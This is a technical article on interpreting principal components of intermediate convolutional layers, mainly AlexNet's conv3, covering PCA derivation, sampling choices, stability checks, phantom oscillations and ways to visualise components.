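# Interpreting the principal components of intermediate convolutional layers through visualisation

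## Convolutional layers and principal components

A convolutional neural network recognises images by passing their pixels through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers from the previous set, and the final layer outputs a score for each possible class. According to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, the first layers respond to edges and simple textures, later ones to more complex textures and patterns, and the last convolutional layers to objects and their parts. The network learns these responses during training, and the hundreds of numbers it computes for each patch of the image are unlabelled.

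Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method for finding the directions along which data varies most. To understand a middle layer, researchers can run PCA on its activations, visualise what lies at each end of a direction, and give the direction a name such as "fur texture" or "vertical edges".

### How a layer describes an image

The third convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is called conv3. It receives a grid of 13 × 13 positions with 256 numbers at each position, and turns it into another 13 × 13 grid with 384 numbers at each position. To compute one of those 384 numbers, the layer takes the 3 × 3 block of input positions centred on the same position, multiplies each of the block's 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 numbers by its own weight, and adds up the products and a constant. These 2,304 weights are called a filter. The layer has 384 filters and applies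 each one at all 169 positions.

A channel is one filter together with its outputs across the grid. For a single image, these outputs form a 13 × 13 map of where some pattern occurs. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compares channels to the simple cells of the primary visual cortex, where a cell responds to a line of one orientation and equivalent cells respond to the same orientation at other positions on the retina. Papers often call a channel a neuron, but others use "neuron" for a channel at a single position, which gives conv3 64,896 neurons instead of 384.

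The activations of all channels at one position form an activation vector, which has 384 entries in conv3. One image yields 169 of these vectors, one per position. The layer applies the same filters at every position, so entry 57 is the same filter's response whether the vector comes from the top left corner or the middle of the image. Researchers can therefore pool vectors from many positions and images into one dataset and apply PCA to it.

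After the weighted sum, each value passes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation. The ReLU also discards information about how negative a value was. *Learned Features* shows a channel of InceptionV1 (another image classifier, also known as GoogLeNet) that wheels activate most strongly, while something that seems to have eyes drives the same channel far below zero. The ReLU turns that large negative value into zero, the same output it gives for every other negative value. It therefore matters whether a researcher collects the vectors before or after the ReLU, since those collected after it never have a negative entry.

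*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines the receptive field of an element as everything in the earlier layers that may affect its value. For an activation vector in conv3, this covers a patch of 99 × 99 pixels in the image. Each position in conv3's input grid depends on a patch of 67 × 67 pixels, and neighbouring positions lie 16 pixels apart. A 3 × 3 filter reaches one position further on every side, which adds 32 pixels to the width. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) lists the same size for an input image of 227 × 227 pixels, so each patch covers about a fifth of the image's area. Two horizontally neighbouring patches share 83 of their 99 columns of pixels.

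The patch that actually influences a vector is much smaller than the theoretical receptive field. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) reports measured receptive fields for an AlexNet-type network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They averaged 51 pixels across in conv3, against a theoretical 99, and 70 in the last pooling layer, against 195. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows mathematically that in deep networks the influence of pixels approaches a bell curve, strong at the centre of the field and weak towards its edges. The middle of the patch is therefore the best guide to what a conv3 vector responds to, and a name that depends on something in the far corner of the photograph is suspect.

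### Why look beyond single channels

A convolutional layer can be interpreted one channel at a time, but a channel does not always correspond to a single concept. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) adjusted synthetic images to strongly activate individual channels of InceptionV1. Many of the results were readable, but one channel in the layer mixed4e responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. From such examples they concluded that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

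The opposite problem is that many channels respond to the same thing. *Learned Features* reports counts from Network Dissection, a method that compares the regions where a channel is most active with regions that people have labelled by hand. The method found 95 dog channels in VGG, another ImageNet classifier. The standard was loose, since a 4% overlap between the two regions was enough for a channel to count. Also, 91 of the 95 were in conv5_3, late in the network, and only 4 were in the earlier conv4_3, so the count is much weaker evidence about middle layers than about late ones.

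The 384 numbers of a conv3 vector can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 384-dimensional space, called the activation space. Each channel is one axis of this space, and a weighted sum of channels, with positive or negative weights, gives another direction in it. A basis is a set of 384 directions that together can describe every point, and the channels are one of infinitely many bases.

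The channels may still be a special basis. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), researchers rotated the axes of AlexNet's conv5 at random and counted how many distinct visual concepts the new axes matched. The count fell as the rotation grew. Later layers can undo the rotation exactly, so it did not change what the network can do, but the channels were easier to interpret than random directions. Olah and colleagues also had the impression from their pictures that random directions were often interpretable, but less often than channels.

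This is an argument for channels, though a random rotation is a weak baseline. PCA chooses its directions from the data, and principal components did better in a later comparison on AlexNet. In 2017 Olah and colleagues wrote that they had almost no clue how to select meaningful directions. PCA offers a simple rule, which is to select the directions along which the layer's activations vary most. These directions are not guaranteed to be meaningful, especially under the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents more features than it has channels.

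### The definition of PCA

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, trace the method to Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling, and note that it became practical for larger datasets only when electronic computers arrived decades later. For a layer with C channels, the method starts from n activation vectors x₁, …, xₙ, each a list of C numbers.

First, centre them. Compute the mean vector and subtract it from every activation vector:

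μ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ

Next, form the covariance matrix, a square table with C rows and C columns:

S = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each channel. The other entries hold the covariances between pairs of channels, which are positive when the two channels tend to rise and fall together and negative when they tend to move in opposite directions.

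The variance of the data along any direction v of length 1 is vᵀSv. Maximising this while holding the length of v at 1 leads to the equation

S vₖ = λₖ vₖ

A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of S. Multiplying it by S scales it by λₖ, its eigenvalue, and leaves it on the same line. The eigenvalue is also the variance along that direction. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on, up to C components.

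The rest of the vocabulary follows. The score of activation vector i on component k is its distance from the mean along that component:

tᵢₖ = vₖᵀ(xᵢ − μ)

The loading of channel j on component k is the j-th entry of vₖ, in other words the weight of that channel in the mixture. The explained variance of component k, as a share of the total, is

λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )

where the sum runs over all C eigenvalues. That sum equals the sum of the channels' own variances, so PCA neither adds nor removes variance. It divides the same total up differently, with as much as possible in the first few directions. By the same token, no other choice of q directions can rebuild the centred data with a smaller total squared error than the first q components.

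The term "principal component" has two meanings. Jolliffe and Cadima use it for the list of scores and find it confusing when others use it for the eigenvector. Neural network researchers mostly use it for the eigenvector, which is a direction.

### An example with two channels

Suppose a layer has two channels, A and B. Each has variance 5, and their covariance is 3. The covariance matrix has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5).

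Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), which is 8 times the vector it started from. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), which is 2 times the original. These are the two eigenvectors, and dividing each by its length, √2, gives the components:

v₁ = (1, 1)/√2, with variance 8

v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, with variance 2

The total variance is 10, the same as 5 + 5. Channels A and B each account for half of it, so their variances give no reason to look at one before the other. The first component accounts for 80% and measures how active the two channels are together. The second accounts for 20% and measures how far A exceeds B.

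Now let the mean be (4, 4) and take the activation vector (7, 5). Its deviation from the mean is (3, 1). The score on the first component is (3 + 1)/√2, or about 2.83, and on the second (3 − 1)/√2, or about 1.41. Multiplying v₁ and v₂ by their scores and adding both to the mean recovers (7, 5) exactly. Using only the first component gives (6, 6), which keeps the average of the two channels but loses the difference between them.

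The example also shows that the ReLU can affect the two ends, or poles, of a component differently. The standard deviation along v₁ is √8, and two standard deviations below the mean is the point (0, 0), where both channels are zero. Any point further down has negative entries, so no image can produce it if the vectors are taken after the ReLU. The ReLU sets no limit in the upward direction.

### What the method leaves open

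The sign of a component is arbitrary. If (1, 1)/√2 solves the eigenvector equation, so does (−1, −1)/√2, with the same eigenvalue, and which of the two appears can depend on the software. Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate this with nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth. All loadings on the first component have the same sign, so the component represents overall size. The large teeth are on the left of their plot, but another program might put them on the right. Only the contrast between the poles is meaningful, and a researcher who names the "positive" pole of a component has to record the component's orientation.

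The fossil example also shows how statisticians usually name components by reading their loadings. On the second component, the three length measurements have negative loadings and the six height and width measurements have positive ones, so the component represents shape. This works because readers already know what the length of a tooth is. In conv3, the loadings refer to 384 channels that have no agreed meaning, so researchers turn to pictures.

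Components are also perpendicular to one another, whatever the data. If a layer represented two visual properties along directions 45 degrees apart, PCA could align with at most one of them, and the other would be spread over several components. Dey, Taylor and colleagues may have encountered this problem in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020). They built an artificial bank of edge filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase, and PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle. They suggest the perpendicularity constraint as a possible reason, since a method without it found all three, but they did not isolate the cause, and the filter bank was a synthetic stand-in for a first layer.

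The most important point for interpretation is that PCA uses only the activations, not what later layers do with them. If the next layer in the two-channel example computes A minus B, its output depends entirely on the second component, which has 20% of the variance, and not at all on the first, which has 80%. A researcher who studied only the first component would describe a real property of the layer that has no effect on the next layer's output.

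*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves that principal components are the best directions for preserving the network's predictions if the later layers leave all distances between activations unchanged and the network classifies every example correctly. The paper calls these assumptions extremely stringent. A classifier is likely to violate the assumption about distances, because it has to give the same answer to photographs of dogs that look nothing alike. The paper adds that PCA chooses components to minimise reconstruction error, not to be meaningful to people.

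### Tuning dimensions

The idea of describing a group of units by what makes them vary together comes from neuroscience. Dey and colleagues use the term "tuning dimension" for a stimulus property, such as the angle of an edge, that explains much of the variation in a group of neurons' activity. They cite studies of the direction of arm movements and of the speed of a moving stimulus in a visual area of the macaque brain. Recording from living neurons is slow and expensive, so finding a group's tuning dimensions tends to take decades of trial and error, but in an artificial network researchers can record every unit's response to a million images.

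Researchers found the first tuning dimensions in image networks by hand. Dey and colleagues point to two cases in InceptionV1. Some researchers flattened the activation space of the middle layer mixed4c into a two-dimensional map and noticed paths along which the number of fruit, the number of people or the blur of foliage changed steadily. Others showed that curve orientation alone explained the responses of a family of curve-detecting channels.

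Dey and colleagues tried to automate the search. They took one activation vector from a random position in each of a million images, used PCA or a similar method to find directions, and made a row of pictures for points along each direction. A person then looked for the attribute that changed along the row. They tried this only on the first two layers of InceptionV1, where earlier work had catalogued the channels and they could predict which attributes should appear. They had no such list for higher layers, which they said would make the results much harder to judge.

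A tuning dimension is a property of images, such as orientation, whereas a principal component is a straight line through activation space. As a curve in an image rotates through a full circle, the activation vector traces a closed loop, which no straight line can follow. PCA would need at least two components to describe this loop, and neither could accurately be called "orientation" on its own.

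The earlier work did not cover the middle layers. Dey, Taylor and colleagues later computed and visualised principal components for every layer of AlexNet, including conv3, in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025).

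## Computing the components and checking that they are stable

The 2025 AlexNet study by Dey and colleagues revises their 2020 paper on tuning dimensions, and both start from a large sample of activation vectors. In the 2020 paper, they sampled one random position from each of a million ImageNet images, excluding the outermost ring of positions. They took this method from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), the source of the two-dimensional map of mixed4c.

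It is a sensible default, but it contains several decisions, and a different decision can produce different components from the same network.

### The layer and the ReLU

Carter and colleagues compared three layers of InceptionV1. They found textures and simple patterns in the early layer, mixed3b, and things that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves and water, in the middle layer, mixed4c. In the late layer, mixed5b, the patterns were close to the output classes. Sand and water were separate in mixed4c, where both supported the class "sandbar", but seemed to have fused into one pattern in mixed5b. The middle layers are therefore a better place to find the parts that the network combines to recognise a sandbar.

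Middle layers also take more work to interpret. Dey and colleagues needed about two minutes per tuning dimension, so at that rate all 384 components of conv3 would take one person almost 13 hours.

The next decision is whether to collect the vectors before or after the ReLU. Suppose channel B is always the exact negative of channel A, and A is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Before the ReLU, one component, A minus B, holds all the variance. After it, at most one of the two channels is above zero at any time. The covariance matrix then has rows of about (0.34, −0.16) and (−0.16, 0.34), and A minus B holds only 73% of the variance. The other 27% lies along A plus B, which had no variance before the ReLU and now measures how strong the contrast between the channels is, whichever way it points.

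Principal components computed from values before or after the ReLU both describe the layer correctly. The next layer receives the values after the ReLU, so those suit a study of what the network does with its activations. The values before the ReLU leave both poles of a component intact, and the 2025 AlexNet study used them. A researcher should not fit components to values from one side of the ReLU and apply them to vectors from the other, because the mean and covariances differ.

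### Which positions

Sampling one random position per image gives every part of the grid except the border an equal chance of being chosen. Dey and colleagues decided against always sampling the centre because that would favour whatever people tend to put in the middle of a photograph.

They could also have kept all positions. In conv3, a million images would then give 169 million vectors, which take up about 260 gigabytes at four bytes per number, compared with 1.5 gigabytes for one position per image. They sampled partly to save memory. For PCA alone, a program can avoid storing the vectors by computing the mean and covariance matrix from running sums.

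A better reason for sampling is that extra positions from the same image add little information. Neighbouring patches in conv3 overlap heavily, and most of the 169 patches in a photograph of a lawn show the same grass. Taking every position from 600 images gives about as many vectors as taking one position from each of 100,000 images, but the second sample is far more varied.

Averaging each channel over the whole grid answers a different question. The total covariance splits into two parts:

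S(total) = S(between images) + S(within images)

The first part is the covariance of the image averages, and the second is the average covariance of the positions around their own image's mean. PCA on spatial averages uses only the first part. If a channel has the value 10 at one position of conv3 and zero at the other 168, its average is 0.06. Averaging therefore nearly removes a small pattern such as an eye, but keeps properties that fill the whole photograph, such as blur or a green background. Single positions are better for a middle layer, where the aim is to describe patches.

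### Which images, and how many

PCA describes the network's response to a particular set of images. Carter and colleagues advise drawing the images from the distribution of interest, and they used the training set to see what the model had learned to recognise. They write that the same method can be used with other images to inspect an unfamiliar dataset.

The mixture of images affects how the components rank. Suppose a share p of the patches shows fur, and the average fur vector lies a distance d from the average of all other vectors. This difference alone adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. That is 0.25d² if half the patches show fur, but 0.0475d², less than a fifth as much, if 5% do. A "fur" component could therefore rank first in pet photographs and fortieth in street scenes for the same network.

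There must be enough images to supply more vectors than channels, because n centred vectors give at most n − 1 components with nonzero variance. Adding more vectors makes the estimated variances more precise. For normally distributed data, the standard error of an estimated variance is about √(2/n) of its value, which is 0.45% for 100,000 vectors and 0.14% for a million. The errors for activations are probably larger, because activations are not normally distributed. Dey and colleagues mention that most of theirs were zero or close to it, and in such data a few large values contribute much of the variance.

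Carter and colleagues generally used a million vectors for their maps but found that 100,000 were often enough. Dey and colleagues also thought that far fewer than a million would probably be enough. These are rules of thumb from related tasks. For a particular layer, a researcher can test this directly by fitting PCA on larger and larger samples until the components of interest stop changing.

### Centring and scaling

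PCA without centring finds the directions with the largest average squared distance from zero, whereas ordinary PCA uses the distance from the mean. Uncentred PCA analyses a matrix that is approximately S + μμᵀ, where S is the covariance matrix and μ is the mean. If the mean is large, μμᵀ dominates.

Suppose the two-channel example, whose covariance matrix has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5), has mean μ = (8, 2). Leaving the data uncentred adds μμᵀ to the covariance matrix, giving rows (69, 19) and (19, 9). The first direction of this new matrix accounts for 96% of the total, but it lies only 2 degrees from the mean and 29 degrees from the true first component. Channels are never negative after the ReLU, so the mean can easily be large. The first component of uncentred data would then mostly show the average patch, and the later components would have to be nearly perpendicular to that average.

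There is little reason to leave the data uncentred, but it is easy to do by accident. In scikit-learn, the Python library that Dey and colleagues used, the PCA function centres the data automatically, while the closely related TruncatedSVD does not.

Whether to rescale the variables is a harder decision. Statisticians often convert each variable to z-scores, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every variable has variance 1. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, a study of simulated neurons, does this to three parameters of the neurons' input before applying PCA.

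The scale of each channel in a layer is partly arbitrary, even though the channels appear to share a unit. Multiplying a conv3 filter and its constant by 10, and dividing the weights that the next layer applies to that channel by 10, changes the principal components but leaves the network's output unchanged. Doing this to channel A changes the covariance matrix to rows (500, 30) and (30, 5). The first component, which used to weight A and B equally, now lies within 4 degrees of A's axis and holds 99% of the variance. PCA on unscaled channels can give different results for two networks that compute the same function.

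Z-scores remove this problem but give rarely active channels as much weight as frequently active ones. A channel with the value 1 on one patch in 10,000 and zero on all others has a standard deviation of 0.01, so after rescaling, that one patch lies 100 standard deviations from the rest. If there are many such channels, rare events and noise can dominate some of the components.

Leaving the channels unscaled is the more cautious default, because their scales result from training. Rerunning the analysis with z-scored channels takes little extra work, and a component that appears in both versions does not depend on the choice of scaling.

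Whitening goes further than z-scores by making the variance equal in every direction. Carter and colleagues found that it could improve their synthetic images, though they did not fully understand why. It is unsuitable before PCA because it removes the differences in variance that PCA uses to rank components.

### How many components to keep

PCA ranks all the components in one calculation, so the first ten are the same whether a researcher keeps ten or a hundred. The number kept affects only how much of the layer the researcher examines.

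A common rule is to keep enough components to reach a fixed share of the variance, but this can leave too many to interpret. *NISP* (2017), a paper on removing unneeded parts of networks, applied a 95% threshold to fully connected layers. LeNet, a small early network, needed 120 of 500 components, and AlexNet's fc7 needed 2,234 of 4,096. Interpreting the AlexNet components at two minutes each would take 74 hours, and the discarded 5% might contain information that a later layer uses. For their interactive demonstration, Dey and colleagues provided 64 components per layer, which would take about two hours at the same rate.

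SOCR, a statistics teaching resource at the University of Michigan, lists three other methods:

- Parallel analysis compares each component with chance. The researcher shuffles every channel's values across the vectors separately, which preserves each channel's variance but destroys its relations with other channels, and then repeats the PCA. A component passes if its variance exceeds that of the shuffled component of the same rank.
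- The broken-stick rule compares the explained variances with the pieces of a stick broken at random. With 384 pieces, the longest has an expected share of 1.7% and the second longest 1.4%.
- Cross-validated reconstruction fits the components on some images and measures how well they rebuild activation vectors from others. This error keeps falling as components are added, so the researcher looks for the point where the improvement levels off.

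Parallel analysis is easy to pass when the sample is large. With z-scored channels and 100,000 vectors, the largest component of the shuffled data for a 384-channel layer has only about 1.13 times the variance of a single channel. Passing the test shows that the channels are correlated, which is expected in a trained network.

Whatever the cut-off, failing to find a property in the retained components is only weak evidence that the layer does not represent it. Dey and colleagues kept 16 components for the first layer of InceptionV1 and did not find the edge frequency or green-red contrast they expected. Either property could have been in a later component or spread over several components.

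### Refitting on new samples

Before visualising the components, the most useful check is to repeat the fit on different images and compare the directions. This can be done by splitting the images into two halves or by using the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size with replacement. If the dataset has several positions per image, all positions from an image should stay together. Otherwise overlapping patches of one photograph end up in both samples and make the components look more stable than they are.

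All components have length 1, so the cosine similarity between component k of one fit and component j of another is their dot product:

cos θ = |vₖᵀwⱼ|

The absolute value is needed because the sign of a component is arbitrary. A similarity of 1 means that the two components lie on the same line, 0.9 means that they are 26 degrees apart, and 0.7 means about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a 384-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.05, so 0.5 is far above chance but still much too low to give both components the same name.

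Comparing every component of one fit with every component of the other shows whether components have swapped places or rotated. If component 7 closely matches component 8 of the new fit, and component 8 matches component 7, the two have swapped places. If component 7 has a similarity of about 0.7 with both components 7 and 8 of the new fit, it has rotated within the plane that the two span, and any name based on its pictures applies only to the first sample. The same problem arises in software that colours feature maps by fitting PCA afresh to each batch of images, so a colour can mean different things in different batches.

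The bootstrap can also test whether the names are stable. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng) applied it to the names that two automatic methods gave to single channels of ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network. For components, the stability of the direction should be tested first, because a name cannot be more stable than the direction it describes.

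### Near-equal variances

Instability usually comes from components whose variances are nearly equal. Suppose two channels have variances of 5.1 and 4.9 and a covariance of 0.2, so that the covariance matrix has rows (5.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 4.9). For two channels with variances a and b and covariance c, where a is larger than b, the angle between the first component and the first channel's axis is

θ = ½ arctan(2c / (a − b))

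In this example, the first component's angle is ½ arctan(0.4/0.2), or 31.7 degrees. If the covariance were −0.2 instead, the angle would be −31.7 degrees, a turn of about 63 degrees.

The correlation between the channels has changed only from 0.04 to −0.04, which could easily happen between two samples of a few hundred vectors. But the first component has changed from 0.85A + 0.53B, the activity of both channels together, to 0.85A − 0.53B, a contrast between them. We couldn't detect this change from the explained variances, because they are 52% and 48% in both cases.

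By comparison, the components of the earlier matrix, with rows (5, 3) and (3, 5), have variances of 8 and 2. If the variance of A rises from 5 to 5.4, the largest change in variance along any direction is 0.4, the same as in the change above, but the first component turns by only 2 degrees.

Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a general limit on this rotation. If S is the true covariance matrix and Ŝ the estimated one, then

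sin θ ≤ 2‖Ŝ − S‖ / gap

The term ‖Ŝ − S‖ is the largest change in variance along any direction. The gap is the difference between the component's variance and the closest variance of any other component, whether ranked above or below it.

In the well-separated example the gap is 6, so the sine is at most 0.8/6 = 0.13, and the component can turn by no more than 8 degrees. In the other example the gap is 0.45, so the limit is 1.8. A sine is never more than 1, so this limit doesn't restrict how far the component can turn. *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (2026) notes that the original Davis–Kahan theorem may also be uninformative when the change is large compared with the gap.

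The limit can also be too pessimistic, because it has to hold for the worst possible change, whereas sampling noise is random. *An $\ell_{\infty}$ Eigenvector Perturbation Bound and Its Application to Robust Covariance Estimation* (2016) notes that classical results of this kind can be suboptimal for random changes, and *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) derives a new bound that works well when the change is unrelated to the original matrix. In practice, refitting is a better way to measure how far the components move, though the formula explains well why they do.

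The variances of neighbouring components tend to get closer together further down the list. The first few components of a layer may therefore be stable while those around number 50 mix freely with one another. A larger sample makes more components stable, but only up to the next pair with almost equal variances.

Sometimes the instability reflects a real property of the layer, such as the closed loop that a rotating curve traces in activation space. If that loop is a circle and all orientations are equally common, every direction in its plane has the same variance, so the two axes that PCA returns are arbitrary. One fit might put curves that open upwards and downwards at opposite ends of the first component, while another might put curves that open left and right there. Naming the component after either pair would be a mistake, because the pair depends on the sample. The plane is stable,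 however, and "curve orientation" would be a good name for it.

Planes can be compared in much the same way as single components. If the columns of V are the two components from one fit and the columns of W are the two from the other, the singular values of WᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles between the planes, as Yu and colleagues explain. If both values are close to 1, the planes nearly coincide. Their theorem also covers groups of components, for which only the gap between the group and the remaining components matters.

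### Image borders and extreme activations

A stable component can still be an artefact, for example of the image border. Convolutional networks usually surround the grid with zeros so that filters can be applied at the edge, and the vectors computed there partly describe this padding. In conv3, 48 of the 169 positions lie on the outermost ring, which is enough to affect a component if a researcher uses all positions.

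Leaving out one ring, as Dey and colleagues did for the first two layers, may not be enough in a middle layer, where receptive fields are larger. In conv3 of a 227-pixel AlexNet, removing the outermost ring leaves 121 positions, and the 99-pixel receptive field still extends beyond the photograph at 40 of them. Only the central 9 × 9 positions are free of padding. One ring is probably enough to remove most of the effect, because the outer part of a receptive field has little influence. An easy test is to average a component's score at each position over several thousand images. If the averages form a frame around the grid, the component measures the border, at least in part. A gradual change from top to bottom is less suspicious, since photographs tend to have sky above and ground below.

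A few extreme activations can also create a component. Variance depends on squared distances, so a single vector among 100,000 that lies 1,000 units from the mean adds about 10 to the variance in its direction. If the layer's strongest component without that vector has a variance of 8, the vector would determine the first component. The bootstrap may reveal this, because about 37% of bootstrap samples will not contain the vector, but it will not reveal an artefact from a few hundred similar images.

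A researcher can compute what share of a component's variance comes from the top 0.1% of squared scores, look at the patches that produced them, and refit without those patches. If the component disappears, it describes those exceptions rather than the layer's usual behaviour. It may still be interesting, for example if the patches all show printed text, but its name should not imply that it describes the layer in general. Some covariance estimates are less sensitive to extreme values, and *Principal component analysis for big data* (2018) reviews their use with heavy-tailed data.

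Plotting the scores of two components against each other is a quick way to notice such problems. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) shows three datasets with identical principal components. One is a single bell-shaped cloud, another is several separate clouds, and the third is the outline of a dinosaur. These differences are visible in a plot but don't affect the components, because PCA uses only means and covariances.

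### Phantom oscillations

*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows that PCA tends to produce oscillating components from data that varies smoothly in time or space, even when nothing in the data oscillates. In a commentary on the paper, Dyer and Kording add that PCA on ordinary images gives similar wave patterns, because neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other.

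The reason is visible in a small model. Imagine positions arranged in a ring, each with variance a, and let each position have covariance b with its two neighbours and zero with all others. Multiplying the covariance matrix by a vector v gives, at position j,

a vⱼ + b(vⱼ₋₁ + vⱼ₊₁)

Now let v be a wave that fits a whole number of times around the ring, vⱼ = cos(ωj). The two neighbours of vⱼ add up to 2 cos(ω) cos(ωj), so the result is (a + 2b cos ω) vⱼ. This is the original wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. If b is positive, the slowest waves have the largest variance in this model, which includes only the similarity of neighbours.

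Random walks show the same effect in time. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, simulated 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions. The scores closely followed their formula, in which the score on component k at step t of n is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Over the whole walk, the first component's scores trace half a cosine wave and the second's trace a full one. Because cos(2x) = 2cos²(x) − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, so a random process appears to follow a U-shaped path. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard*, the first component of a random walk tends to hold at least 61% of the variance, so a component that explains a large share of the variance may still come from a random walk.

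U shapes appear in many kinds of data. EMBL's *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling* discusses one that a method closely related to PCA produces from the voting records of the 2005 United States House of Representatives.

The risk of wave patterns in a convolutional layer's components depends on the sampling. With one random position from each of many unrelated images, neither the vectors nor the channels have a natural order along which a wave could form. The risk is greater if a researcher treats the whole conv3 grid as one list of 64,896 numbers per image. Neighbouring positions will then have similar values, and some of the first components may contrast the left half of the grid with the right, or the centre with the edge. Naming a left-right component "object on the left" would read too much into it.

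Ordered images carry the same risk. Whitely (2025) applies PCA to the pixels of 72 photographs of a car, taken every 5 degrees around a full circle. The camera's movement alone should produce smooth waves in the scores. If the photographs were fed into a network, the scores of a middle layer would probably also form waves, but these would be poor evidence that the network has a special representation of viewing angle.

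Small shifts can produce extra components too. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons with the same bell-shaped response over time but slightly different delays τ. For small delays, z(t + τ) is approximately z(t) + τz′(t), so PCA finds the common response z and a second component shaped like its derivative z′. Channels that detect the same pattern a few pixels apart could produce the same result. The second component would then describe the spacing of the filters, although a reader looking at its pictures might mistake it for a new visual feature.

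One test for phantom oscillations is to run PCA on random data with the same smoothness as the real activations. If similar waves appear, smoothness alone is enough to explain the real ones. Another test is to fit PCA on one part of the sequence and apply it to the rest. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017) fitted PCA on the first half of a random walk and applied it to the second half, where the apparent dominance of the first component largely disappeared.

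Independent evidence can also justify trusting an otherwise doubtful pattern. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) found turning points in a PCA plot of how transformers changed during training. The paper treats them as meaningful only because they agree with a separate measurement, the models' error on unfamiliar data.

### The untrained-network control

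A component may also come from the images and the architecture rather than from training. To check, a researcher can repeat the analysis on a network with the same layers but random weights, using the same images and positions.

Random filters already preserve much of the structure of photographs. If a network has no constant terms, doubling the contrast of a zero-centred input doubles every ReLU activation. High-contrast patches therefore tend to raise many channels together, and the first component of an untrained layer may well be contrast. If so, finding contrast as the first component of a trained conv3 would be little evidence of what the network learned.

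Components of the trained and untrained networks can be compared by their scores, because every patch has a score in both. Cosine similarity between the components would be meaningless, since channel 57 in one network does not correspond to channel 57 in the other. If a trained component's scores correlate strongly with those of an untrained component, training did not create the property that they share. A stricter test is to predict the trained component's scores from all the channels of the untrained layer, fitting on half the images and testing on the other half. Both comparisons need several sets of random weights, as a single set may be unusual. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer is a useful alternative to random weights, because it preserves their sizes but destroys the patterns in the filters.

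The random rotation in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* cannot replace this control, because the principal components rotate along with the data and every patch keeps the same scores.

A component that also appears in untrained networks may still matter, since later layers can learn to use a property that even random filters provide. The control tests only whether training produced the component. This is the relevant test for names such as "fur texture", which imply that the network has learned something about animals.

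## Turning a component into pictures

Researchers turn a component into pictures in four ways. They find the real patches with the most extreme scores, find the patches nearest to chosen points along the component, synthesise an image that produces a particular activation, or colour each position in a photograph by its score.

The methods can give different impressions of the same component, mostly because they treat the rest of the activation vector differently. Any activation vector x splits into two perpendicular parts:

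x − μ = t v + r

Here t is the patch's score on component v, and r is the rest of the patch's difference from the mean. The length of r is the off-component distance. By Pythagoras' theorem, the patch's squared distance from the mean is t² + ‖r‖².

The off-component part is usually larger. Suppose a component explains 5% of the variance in conv3, about 19 times the average share. For a patch that scores three standard deviations above the mean, t² is 9 × 5% = 45% of the layer's total variance. If the patch is otherwise typical, ‖r‖² is 95% of that total. The component then accounts for only a third of the patch's squared distance from the mean, and it would account for half only if the score reached 4.4 standard deviations. Most of what a viewer sees in a high-scoring patch may therefore be unrelated to the component.

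### Patches with extreme scores

The simplest method is to compute the score of every patch in a large set of photographs, sort the scores, and show the patches at the two ends:

positive pole: the patches with the largest vᵀ(xᵢ − μ)

negative pole: the patches with the smallest vᵀ(xᵢ − μ)

Each picture is a crop of the receptive field. Fading the outer part of the crop helps because that part has little influence on the vector. Allowing only one patch per photograph also helps, since otherwise the top nine could all come from the same one.

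This method has no settings to tune, and every picture is an input the network could receive. But it can't separate things that often appear together in photographs. If most of the dogs in the dataset stand on lawns, the top patches of a fur component will also contain grass, and you can't tell from the patches alone whether the grass contributes to the score. Olah and colleagues give this in *Feature Visualization* as the main reason to synthesise images instead.

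Nine patches are also a tiny part of the data. If a million scores are normally distributed, the top nine all lie more than 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. A component is supposed to describe variation across all patches, but these nine may look nothing like the patches one or two standard deviations from the mean.

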